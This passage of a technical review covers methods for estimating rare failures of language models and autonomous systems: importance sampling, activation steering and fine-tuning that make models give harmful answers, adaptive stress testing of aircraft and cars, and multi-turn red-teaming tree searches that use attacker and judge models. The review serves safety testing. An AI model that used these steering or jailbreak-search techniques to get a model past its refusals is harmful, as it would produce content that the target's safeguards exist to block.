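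$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The ratio $w$ is the output's *weight*. Suppose a failure that appears in one in a million of the original model's outputs appears in half of the altered model's, and the alteration made every failing output 500,000 times as likely. Each failure in the sample then counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failing output that the original can.

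Its precision depends on the altered model's failure rate, $\mu_q$, and on how uneven the weights are. Let $v$ be the variance of the weights among failing outputs, divided by the square of their mean. The relative standard error $r$ satisfies

$$r^2 = \frac{1-\mu_q+v}{n\,\mu_q}.$$

In the example, all failing outputs have the same weight, so $v = 0$ and 100 samples are enough for a 10% error, compared with 100 million for Monte Carlo sampling.

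### Why long outputs are a problem

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an output with $N$ tokens is a product of $N$ ratios:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Small mismatches therefore compound. Suppose that, among failing outputs, each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logarithm of the weight, which corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 10% between the two models' probabilities. After 1,000 tokens, the variance of the logarithm is $1{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$. When the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the quantity has a relative variance of $e^{\sigma^2}-1$, so $v$ is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

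| Length of output | $v$ | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.65 | 230 |
| 1,000 tokens | 22,000 | 4.4 million |
| 2,000 tokens | 490 million | 97 billion |

Monte Carlo needs 100 million samples for this failure, regardless of the text's length. Importance sampling needs far fewer samples for a sentence, somewhat fewer for a page, and about 1,000 times as many for two pages.

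The estimate also tends to be too low. In the 1,000-token case, the median weight is less than 1% of the average, and about half of the total weight comes from one in every 1,300 failing outputs. A tester who draws a few hundred samples will usually miss those outputs. This concentration of weight is called *weight collapse*, and a common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a high value doesn't prove that the sample is good, because outputs that were never drawn can't lower it.

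### Steering the model towards the failure

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model by *activation steering*. They average the model's internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then take the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely.

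To keep the weights under control, they blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens. Tokens after the switch don't change the weight, because they come from the original model. Switching early suits harmful questions, because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses.

The researchers put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 random attempts at each. Importance sampling produced matching probability estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples.

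The reference values are rough, however. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 attempts contain about one harmful answer, so the reference could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The comparison also leaves out questions that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, where a better method would be most useful.

A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor predictor for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times. For Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was about one in a million, but for the worst rewording it was 19%. As with repeated runs of one agent task, the tester may learn more from new prompts than from more samples of the same one.

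### Retraining the model to fail

Yang and colleagues change the model's parameters with a method called Iterative Unalignment, which trains a small add-on to the model. The training tries to increase a *surrogate*, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, while staying close to the original model's probabilities at every token. The method uses the effective sample size to adjust the balance between these competing goals during training.

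In most of their test events, a particular rare token appeared somewhere in a short text. The surrogate was that token's log probability, averaged over every position. These events have no special connection to safety, but the researchers could calculate their true probabilities accurately, even at $10^{-9}$. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token at each position, so every ordinary text provides information about the rare token, even if the token doesn't appear in it.

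With GPT-2 Small, 50-token texts and events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while Monte Carlo needed 92 million. Even with training included, the method reduced computation by a factor of about 950, and by a factor of more than 800 at the other lengths and accuracy levels shown for events this rare. Across 80 settings with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, some of them with the 2.6-billion-parameter model Gemma-2, the median reduction was a factor of 5,670.

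Savings were much smaller when the failure required several tokens. The table shows three events in which GPT-2 Small had to produce three words in a given order within 10 tokens. The accuracy requirement was the same.

| Words, in order | Probability | Monte Carlo samples | Samples from altered model | Saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
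| a, the, king | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, connect | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |

In the first row, the method used about 60 times as much computation as Monte Carlo. In every row, it used as much computation as about 68,000 ordinary samples, nearly all of it for training. Monte Carlo needs about $3/\mu$ samples for this accuracy, because the samples must include at least one failure with 95% probability. The method therefore saves computation here only for events rarer than about one in 23,000. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11.

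### Rewriting texts to make them more extreme

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use an approach from statistical physics that needs no altered model. They choose a score $\phi(y)$ for finished texts and sample from the *tilted* distribution

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y)}{Z(\lambda)},$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative $\lambda$ makes high-scoring texts more common, and a positive one makes them rarer.

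To draw from this distribution, the method cuts a text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It usually keeps the new version if the score moved in the wanted direction, and sometimes keeps it if the score moved the other way. After many rewrites at several values of $\lambda$, the researchers combine all the samples to reconstruct the original distribution. The basic method requires only the model's completions, not access to its parameters.

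Dorman and colleagues tried the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. They looked for 100-token continuations that were unusually hard to read or had an unusually high or low probability. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples, the method reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling would be expected to find. Some of the hardest to read consisted largely of the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The estimates for the rarest texts are uncertain because doubling the number of rewriting steps still changed some of them substantially. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

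Yang and colleagues tested this approach on their rare tokens. It worked for moderately common events but never produced one with a probability below about $10^{-5}$, even with 38% more computation than their own method. Rewriting changes one text at a time, so it can miss failures that look very different from the texts it already has.

### What the multilevel methods use as a progress score

Several multilevel methods from 2026 differ mainly in where they get their progress score.

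Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, by Liu and colleagues, uses a classifier's score to train a *twist*, a learned function that adjusts the model's next-token probabilities in favour of texts that are likely to end in the failure. The ideal twist is the ideal progress score described earlier, the chance that a given prefix leads to the failure. As Xun, Johnson and colleagues explain in *PosteriorBench* (2026), the twist is trained on samples with progressively higher classifier scores, so it can start learning before any full failure appears.

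*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes the score from the internal state of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether an answer is unsafe. The best score for chatbot attacks was the position of that state along the single direction in which the states vary most. Estimates based on it were within 2.6% of the reference probabilities on average, but the references were uncertain by about 28%. The failures were also not rare in the data. The attacks succeeded 5 to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied these rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. The method also needs labelled failures to calibrate how a high score converts into a failure probability. On a different style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old calibration and 2.9% with a new one.

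Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure two failures that come in degrees, overlong answers and repetitive ones. The progress score is the length or repetitiveness of the answer. Their method, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into strings of tokens to use as prompts, and applies subset simulation to the random numbers. It needs only the model's answers, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. That few evaluations can give only a crude estimate. Under the ideal conditions of the last section, two levels of 100 evaluations would measure a probability of 1% with an error of about 42%. The probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

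*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations. It estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next token, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The method fits a distribution to ordinary activations, samples from it, and copies the samples whose scores are closest to making the target token the top choice. Its accuracy is limited by how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations.

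In tests on language models with one to four layers, the best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could win because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might well prefer overestimates.

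Logit path extrapolation starts from a model in which the failure is common and extrapolates to the model under test, without using weights or levels. This reduces the number of runs by up to a factor of 30. Its estimates, like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, depend on the trend continuing into a range where the tester has no data.

Other researchers express the goal as "five nines", a reliability of 99.999%, or at most one failure in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. Eshra and colleagues list *Five-Nines*, by Kim and colleagues, among the methods that estimate rare outcomes over a distribution of inputs rather than over many sampled answers to one prompt.

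### A comparison on a billion labelled responses

These studies used different models, failures and measures of success, so their savings aren't comparable. *PosteriorBench* compares a range of methods on the same tasks. Xun and colleagues used Qwen3.5-0.8B to generate 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts. Most tests limit responses to 50 tokens. They used a simple text search to check each response for seven behaviours, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. The benchmark has 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour, and the probability of the behaviour ranges from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$.

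Each method must build a sampler that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time and uses at most twice as much compute per response as the original model. The benchmark then compares the sampler's examples of the behaviour with the original model's. Let $p_S$ be the probability of a response among the original model's examples, and $q_S$ its probability among the sampler's. The *forward KL divergence* is the average of $\ln(p_S/q_S)$ over the original model's examples. It is high if the sampler rarely shows the behaviour in some of the ways the original model does. The *reverse* divergence is the average of $\ln(q_S/p_S)$ over the sampler's examples, and it is high if those examples are unrealistic.

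The forward divergence also determines how useful the sampler is for estimating a probability. An accurate estimate takes about

$$\frac{e^{\text{forward KL}}}{\mu_q}$$

samples, where $\mu_q$ is again the rate at which the sampler shows the behaviour.

No method was both faithful and light on computation. Prompting and steering needed little computation but barely improved beyond about 100,000 *inferences*. An inference is the benchmark's unit of computation, roughly one response generated or scored. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour kept improving, and caught up with prompting and steering after about a million inferences. More sophisticated training methods from earlier research almost never beat this fine-tuning when given the same amount of computation.

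One task is to sample responses that swear when a user asks what "get sandbagged" means. The original model swears in about one in 18,000 responses.

| Method | Inferences to build the sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of many system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The steered model's example was mostly gibberish with a swear word in it. The prompted model's output is more readable, but its forward divergence is 25.1, so estimating the probability accurately from its samples would take at least 80 billion of them. Monte Carlo would measure the probability to within 10% with 1.8 million responses, about half as many as it took just to build the fine-tuned sampler.

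The same is true across the benchmark. At its largest budget, about 4 million inferences, fine-tuning produced a sampler whose probability estimates were off by a factor of about four on average. Fine-tuning used about 3 million of those inferences to generate ordinary responses and find training examples among them. Counting how often the rare event occurred in those responses would measure even a probability of $10^{-5}$ with an error of about 18%. The best prompting methods were off by factors of roughly 20 to 90. Samplers with too few samples mostly underestimated the probabilities, as expected from weight collapse.

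The fine-tuned sampler is still useful to a developer who wants thousands of realistic examples of a failure, to study it or to train a monitor. It could generate them with much less compute than the original model.

Xun and colleagues also tried a few harder cases. Prompting and steering still had high divergences on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. They also tested two behaviours that only an AI judge can recognize, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these than on the main benchmark, although the behaviours occurred in more than one in 5,000 responses. One reason is that the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, the same compounding that makes weights collapse.

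### Why yes-or-no failures are the hard case

PosteriorBench gives each method only a label for whether a response shows the behaviour. Until the first example appears, every response has the same label, so a method that learns from labels alone has nothing to learn from. Finding that example takes $1/\mu$ samples on average, and the method was supposed to avoid drawing that many. The earlier training methods failed mostly on the eight rarest tasks, where the original model shows the behaviour less than once in 10,000 responses.

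Fine-tuning on real failures can't avoid the computation needed to find them, however rare they are, for the same reason that a learned progress score can't. With about a million inferences, the typical training set in the benchmark contained 304 examples, three times as many as are needed to measure the failure probability to within 10%.

The methods with large savings had more to go on:

| Study | What guides the search | Output studied |
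|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Probability of the target token at every position | Up to 50 tokens |
| Dorman and colleagues | Readability or probability of the text | 100 tokens |
| Angell and colleagues | Difference between safe and unsafe examples | One answer |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | Internal state of a safety judge | One turn of a conversation |
| Eshra and colleagues | Length or repetitiveness of the answer | One answer |
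| Parulekar and Liu | Score on the model's internal activations | One token |

Most of these methods use a graded signal that shows how close they are to the rare event. The surrogate that Yang and colleagues use is especially informative because it shows at every position exactly how close the model is to writing the rare token. Contrastive twist learning, one of the training methods in PosteriorBench, had looked more efficient than fine-tuning in earlier research that gave it a graded signal, but it lost that advantage when it had only yes-or-no labels. Xun and colleagues left out methods that require graded scores, including the one by Liu and colleagues, so their results don't contradict the large savings, but they do show that those savings depend on having a graded signal.

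Steering is a partial exception, because it worked for Angell and colleagues but did badly in PosteriorBench with the same yes-or-no labels. The kind of behaviour probably explains much of the difference. Models have an internal direction related to refusing, and pushing against it early in an answer leads naturally to harmful text. There may be no comparable direction for a behaviour such as mentioning goblins. In PosteriorBench, steering reached the required 10% rate on all the tasks for some behaviours and on none for others, regardless of rarity.

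To estimate how often an agent will delete a database, a tester may be able to construct a signal by hand. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition, such as the probability that the agent issues a delete command. The signal can also favour many harmless runs, but it should cover every important way of failing. If it doesn't cover runs in which the agent destroys a database by overwriting it, the altered model may rarely produce those runs, and the estimate will probably be too low.

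### From short answers to agents

None of these seven studies tested an agent over a multi-step run. Six concern a single response or a single token. The seventh, *SCARCE*, uses records of 20-turn attacks but estimates the failure probability of each turn separately. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations, which multiplies the weights of the model's turns, but they haven't tested it.

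If the environment, such as a website, responds in the same way to the original and the altered agent, the probabilities of its responses cancel out of the weight in that formula, and only the agent's own tokens add noise. For an agent that writes 20,000 tokens, keeping $v$ at about 1 requires the noise in the log-weight to be no more than about 0.006 per token. A tester could avoid this by using the altered model for only 50 tokens and the original for the rest, but would need to know which 50 tokens decide whether the failure happens.

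Building the altered agent adds to the cost. Iterative Unalignment trained each altered model on 38,400 sampled texts. The same number of agent runs would cost about $6,500 at $0.17 per run and $6.5 million at $168 per run. Steering and retraining also require access to the model's parameters, which an outside tester of a commercial model usually doesn't have.

A tester can sometimes alter the environment instead. The earlier password leak needs three events, each with a one-in-ten chance. If the tester makes the upload fail and sends the request to post the log in every run, the leak occurs in one run in ten instead of one in 1,000, and every leak has the same weight of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Measuring the leak's probability to within 10% then takes 900 runs instead of 100,000. Because the tester hasn't changed the agent, the weights can't collapse, however many tokens it writes. But the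 tester has to know how often uploads fail and such requests arrive in normal use, and guess which events lead to the leak.

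## What did adaptive stress testing find in aircraft and driving systems?

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a search algorithm to choose the events in a system's environment, so the tester doesn't have to guess which ones lead to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* as a way to find the most likely path to a failure in a simulator. It has worked best on aircraft and cars, where a tester can measure in feet or metres how close a run came to failure.

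### Rewarding likely failures

The tester needs a simulator that contains both the system under test and its environment, and a probability model for the *disturbances*, which are random events such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's change of speed. At each step the algorithm picks a disturbance $x_t$, the simulator moves from state $s_t$ to the next one, and the run continues until it fails or reaches a time limit. The goal is to find the disturbances that maximize

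$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{among runs that end in a failure.}$$

This is a problem for reinforcement learning, with the disturbances as the actions. The reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty of $-d$ if it ends without one, where $d$ is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failing
- $\ln p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for each disturbance along the way, which penalizes unlikely ones

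The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the most likely failing run gets the highest total. The miss distance is the progress score, which helps the algorithm before it has found any failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used a reward of this kind for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A run without a collision lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end, so a miss by 1 metre scored about −11,000. The collisions that the search found lost only 2 to 161 points, all as penalties for unlikely disturbances. These collisions all scored higher than any near miss, and the search could then look for more likely collisions.

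### Searching through random seeds

Lee and colleagues searched with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. From each state $s$ in the tree, it picks the disturbance $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,x)$ is the average reward of earlier runs that continued with $x$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the algorithm picked $x$ there. The second term is a bonus that is larger for disturbances the algorithm has tried less often. With $c = 100$, the value Lee and colleagues used, a disturbance tried 10 times in 1,000 visits gets a bonus of 83, and one tried 500 times gets 12. When a run leaves the tree, the algorithm adds the new state, finishes the run with random disturbances, and updates the averages along the path.

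Wind speed can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm that always tried new disturbances first would never return to a promising one. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new disturbance from a state only while the number already tried there is below $kN(s)^\alpha$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to that state. With the paper's settings of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a state visited 2,000 times can have about 320 branches.

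The collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read, so they had the algorithm choose *seeds*, the numbers that initialize a simulator's random number generator, instead of disturbances. One seed per step fixes every random event in that step, so a list of seeds determines the whole run, and the algorithm can return to any earlier point by replaying the list up to that point. After each step, the simulator only has to output the likelihood of the disturbance, the miss distance, and whether a failure has occurred.

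This makes it possible to test a black box, provided all the simulator's randomness comes from the generator. But replaying takes more computation than restoring a snapshot, because the simulator has to repeat the early steps. Neighbouring seeds also produce unrelated disturbances. If seed 17 produces a useful gust, seed 18 may produce one in the opposite direction, so the algorithm can't improve a disturbance by adjusting its seed slightly.

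### Near-collisions between aircraft

The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. A run failed if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Each search started from one fixed encounter and varied how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction, for up to 50 one-second steps. With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while Monte Carlo sampling found none in the same computing time. The search couldn't show whether a near-collision was impossible in the other 82 or just hard to find. In a set of 100 three-aircraft encounters, it found near-collisions in 25, using 1,000 runs for each.

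Most of the near-collisions required several unlucky events. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb began climbing from below the other. The three-aircraft searches found a design flaw that the developers already knew about. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same vertical instruction, which did nothing to separate them. Finding this known flaw is good evidence that the method can find real problems.

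Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that one system handled and the other didn't. In *differential* stress testing, the algorithm feeds the same seeds to two simulators, one for each system, and gets the highest reward when the first system fails and the second stays far from failure. They searched 2,700 encounters with 3,000 runs each and kept the ten highest-reward paths from each encounter. ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded in 28 of these paths, which came from 10 encounters. When they swapped the systems, TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 39 paths from 22 encounters.

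The failures of ACAS X pointed to a trade-off in its design. It alerts pilots later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, which can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The counts of 28 and 39 depend on where the algorithm searched, so they don't measure how much safer one system is than the other. Separate tests on 75 million simulated encounters compared their safety and estimated the probability of a near-collision at $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$ with ACAS X and $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$ with TCAS.

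### Pedestrians and flight plans

Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances directly. They reported that the network needed less than 1% as many simulated steps as tree search. That figure holds in only two of their three scenarios, and only because they multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to allow for repeated searches.

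Without that multiplication, tree search took about 4.9 million and 16 million steps to find a collision in those two scenarios, and training the network took 800,000 and 1 million. In the remaining scenario, tree search needed only about 18,500 steps, while the network still took 800,000. The car in that scenario ignored people until they stepped into the road, so it would hit a pedestrian who kept walking. A few ordinary simulations would probably have revealed this too, but the paper doesn't compare either method with Monte Carlo sampling.

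Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) did make that comparison in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. They tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path, using routes from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They counted a turn as a failure if its stated length didn't match its angle and radius. Each method had 5,000 evaluations.

| Method | Failures | First failure at evaluation |
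|---|---|---|
| Sampling routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Monte Carlo sampling of waypoints and winds | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The *cross-entropy method* repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the samples that came closest to failing.

The count of 4,394 failures overstates the advantage of adaptive stress testing. Once tree search has found a failure, it devotes much of its search to likelier variations of it, and many of these failures came from listing the same waypoint twice in a row. The times to the first failure are also weak evidence, because they come from one trial per method. At a rate of 5 failures per 5,000 samples, finding the first takes about 1,000 samples on average, so Monte Carlo sampling was lucky to find one at sample 128. More convincingly, only adaptive stress testing found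 failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one of these, two waypoints 486 feet apart made the predicted turn overshoot by about 3 nautical miles.

### Measuring the distance to a broken rule

*Falsification* is the general name for searching for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement. Engineers often write the requirement in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A *robustness value* then measures how far a run is from breaking it. For the rule "the car always stays more than 2 metres from the pedestrian", the value is

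$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - 2),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$. If the closest approach is 5 metres, $\rho = 3$. If it is 1.5 metres, $\rho = -0.5$, and the negative sign means that the car broke the rule.

An "eventually" rule uses the maximum instead of the minimum. For "the car slows to below 0.1 metres per second within 10 steps", the value is the largest $0.1 - v_t$ over those steps, where $v_t$ is the speed. If a rule requires two conditions, its value is the smaller of their values, and if it requires at least one of them, its value is the larger. These operations can be nested, so even a complicated requirement gives a single number that can be used as a progress score.

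However, the units affect the search. If a rule combines a distance in metres with a speed, changing the speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour can change which of the two determines the minimum, and so which one the algorithm tries to reduce.

Falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo use general optimization methods to minimize the robustness value. Lee and colleagues point out that this approach finds the most severe violation, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one. The difference matters on roads because another driver can always cause a crash by swerving at the last moment.

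### Repeated and unavoidable failures

A search that favours likely disturbances can still return failures that don't help the car's designer. In two of the three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the designer had nothing to fix. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. All 25 failures that the search returned involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car.

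They added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. With the same number of search iterations, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. In four others, a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in the remaining six, one car got too close to the other.

To exclude unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. The fraction of the run spent breaking the rules also replaced the miss distance in the reward. The search then found, for example, a case in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian. Both changes require the tester to decide in advance what makes failures different or blameworthy, and that choice affects which failures the search returns.

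A tester may also have no miss distance to include in the reward. The remaining reward terms can then steer the search away from failures, because they penalize unlikely disturbances and a well-designed system usually fails only after such disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the miss distance from the reward in a harder version of the pedestrian crossing, with runs of 50 or 100 steps. Tree search and deep reinforcement learning found no collisions, but a modified Go-Explore did. It grouped situations by the step number and the approximate size of the latest disturbance, so it didn't need access to the simulator's internal state. It returned to earlier points by replaying disturbances.

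### From one failure to a failure probability

For one near-collision, Lee and colleagues report a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. This figure describes one exact sequence of disturbances, not the chance of a near-collision or even of that type of near-collision, since a great many similar sequences could have the same result. Similarly, any particular sequence of 50 coin tosses has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, although every set of 50 tosses produces a sequence that unlikely.

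Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that such figures can make a system look exceptionally safe. They use the search results to estimate the real probability of failure. A neural network learns which disturbances push the system towards failure. The tester then samples from an environment that usually adds those disturbances, and corrects the estimate with importance sampling.

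Lipkis and Agogino tested a method for estimating failure probability on a simulated aircraft that drifts sideways in random gusts for 10 steps and fails if it lands too far from the centre of the runway. The example is simple enough to calculate the exact probability, which is $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million further runs, the estimate was $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. Monte Carlo sampling would need more than 10 trillion runs for the same relative error. But the aircraft did nothing to correct its course, and they expect worse estimates over long horizons. The estimates are also consistently too low if the network hasn't finished learning.

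Other methods mainly aim to estimate the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) finds individual failures, including the most likely, while estimating that probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes searches that converge on a single failure and uses importance sampling to cover a wider range of failures.

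All these probabilities depend on the simulator's model of the disturbances. In the landing example, each gust is independent of the last. If a single gust of the same average strength lasted all 10 steps instead, the failure probability would rise from $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$ to about one in 640. In the aircraft simulator, pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay and never received the early traffic warnings that real pilots get, so sudden swerves towards another aircraft are probably even rarer in reality than in the model.

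### Traffic and robots in 2026

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) applied tree search to simulated traffic on real street layouts from Hong Kong. The algorithm controlled one vehicle, and the others reacted to it. It caused collisions in 85% of search episodes, compared with 76% when the reward ignored comfort and realism. No collisions occurred when the vehicle followed its standard driving model, but this is a weak baseline because that model is designed to avoid them. Random manoeuvres would have been a better test of how much the search helped.

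In an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Triggering the Inevitable*, Girma (2026) replaced the fixed search algorithm with an AI agent. The agent read a simulated robot's documentation and a description of a failure, then wrote and tested its own method for causing it. Such failures can be as rare as one run in $10^8$. In three environments, with 15 random seeds, the finished method always caused the failure on its first run, as did a program with access to the simulator's code. A language model that had the same description but couldn't run experiments never caused the failure in the conveyor-belt environment.

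The average of 1.00 runs excludes the one-time work of developing the method. According to Girma, the agent saved enough effort to offset this work within one seed for the conveyor belt and within five for a block-handling task. An agent that understands how a system works can evidently avoid the exponential number of runs needed to guess the right sequence of events. However, this agent already knew which failure to look for.

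### What does "close to failure" mean for text?

A robustness value is less helpful for an agent that writes text. A rule such as "the agent never posts publicly after opening the configuration file" has only true-or-false parts, so every run that obeys it gets the same value, and the tester needs another way to measure how close a run came to breaking it.

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) used tree search to look for prompt changes that made a model's repeated answers disagree. They had small language models drive a simulated car on a highway and froze the traffic at one moment. The search could then hide a sensor reading, add noise, reorder the details, remove worked examples, or switch between cautious and aggressive instructions. After each change, the model chose an action five times,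 and the reward was the increase in the entropy of its choices or in a similar measure of their variety.

Disagreement measures a model's uncertainty, which can be low even when a crash is close. If the model's output is to accelerate into the car ahead all five times, the entropy is zero. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also scored the chosen actions by how badly they turned out in the simulator. This score is closer to a miss distance, but it requires a way to evaluate each action.

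Their search also covered a single decision instead of a whole run, with only 240 possible prompts. Testing every prompt five times in 20 traffic situations takes 24,000 answers, which they say can cost more than $100. A search becomes more valuable as the options multiply, and 20 more on-off changes would raise the number of prompts to about 250 million.

Another option is to measure how often the model succeeds. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) adds distracting text to questions and uses the model's success rate to decide which versions to develop further. *ProbeLLM* (2026) directs its tree search towards test questions that have led to failures. These scores work well for common mistakes. But when failures are rare, almost every sample is a success, so the scores hardly vary and may give the search no guidance.

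Testers also need a probability for each disturbance, or the search may return messages that no user would send. Radar data can show how pilots fly, but testing an agent would require a comparable model of users' requests, tool errors and web pages. The search can also be expensive. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 runs for each encounter, and the same number for one agent task would cost $340 at $0.17 per run or $336,000 at $168 per run.

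## How do tree searches over conversations decide which branches to keep?

Text has no natural miss distance, so tree searches over conversations usually get one from an AI judge. These searches are a form of *red-teaming*, in which the tester plays an attacker. The usual aim is to get a harmful answer to a request that the model should refuse. Most of the searches share a loop:

1. A tester model reads the conversation so far and proposes several next messages.
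2. The target model replies to each message, which creates several longer conversations.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores the replies.
4. The search drops the weakest conversations and repeats the loop on the rest, until a reply counts as a failure or the conversations reach a maximum length.

Suppose the tester model proposes $w$ messages each time, the conversations last $d$ turns, and the search keeps $k$ of them after each turn, where $k$ is at most $w$. The first turn takes $w$ queries to the target and each later turn takes $kw$, for a total of

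$$w + (d-1)kw.$$

Without pruning, a search of $d$ turns takes $w + w^2 + \dots + w^d$ queries. If the search tries four continuations of each conversation and keeps four conversations after each turn ($w = k = 4$), pruning reduces a five-turn search from 1,364 queries to 68, and a 20-turn search from 1.5 trillion to 308. The number of queries then grows linearly with length, but the 20-turn search completes only 16 of about a trillion possible conversations, so its success depends on keeping the right branches.

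### Three designs

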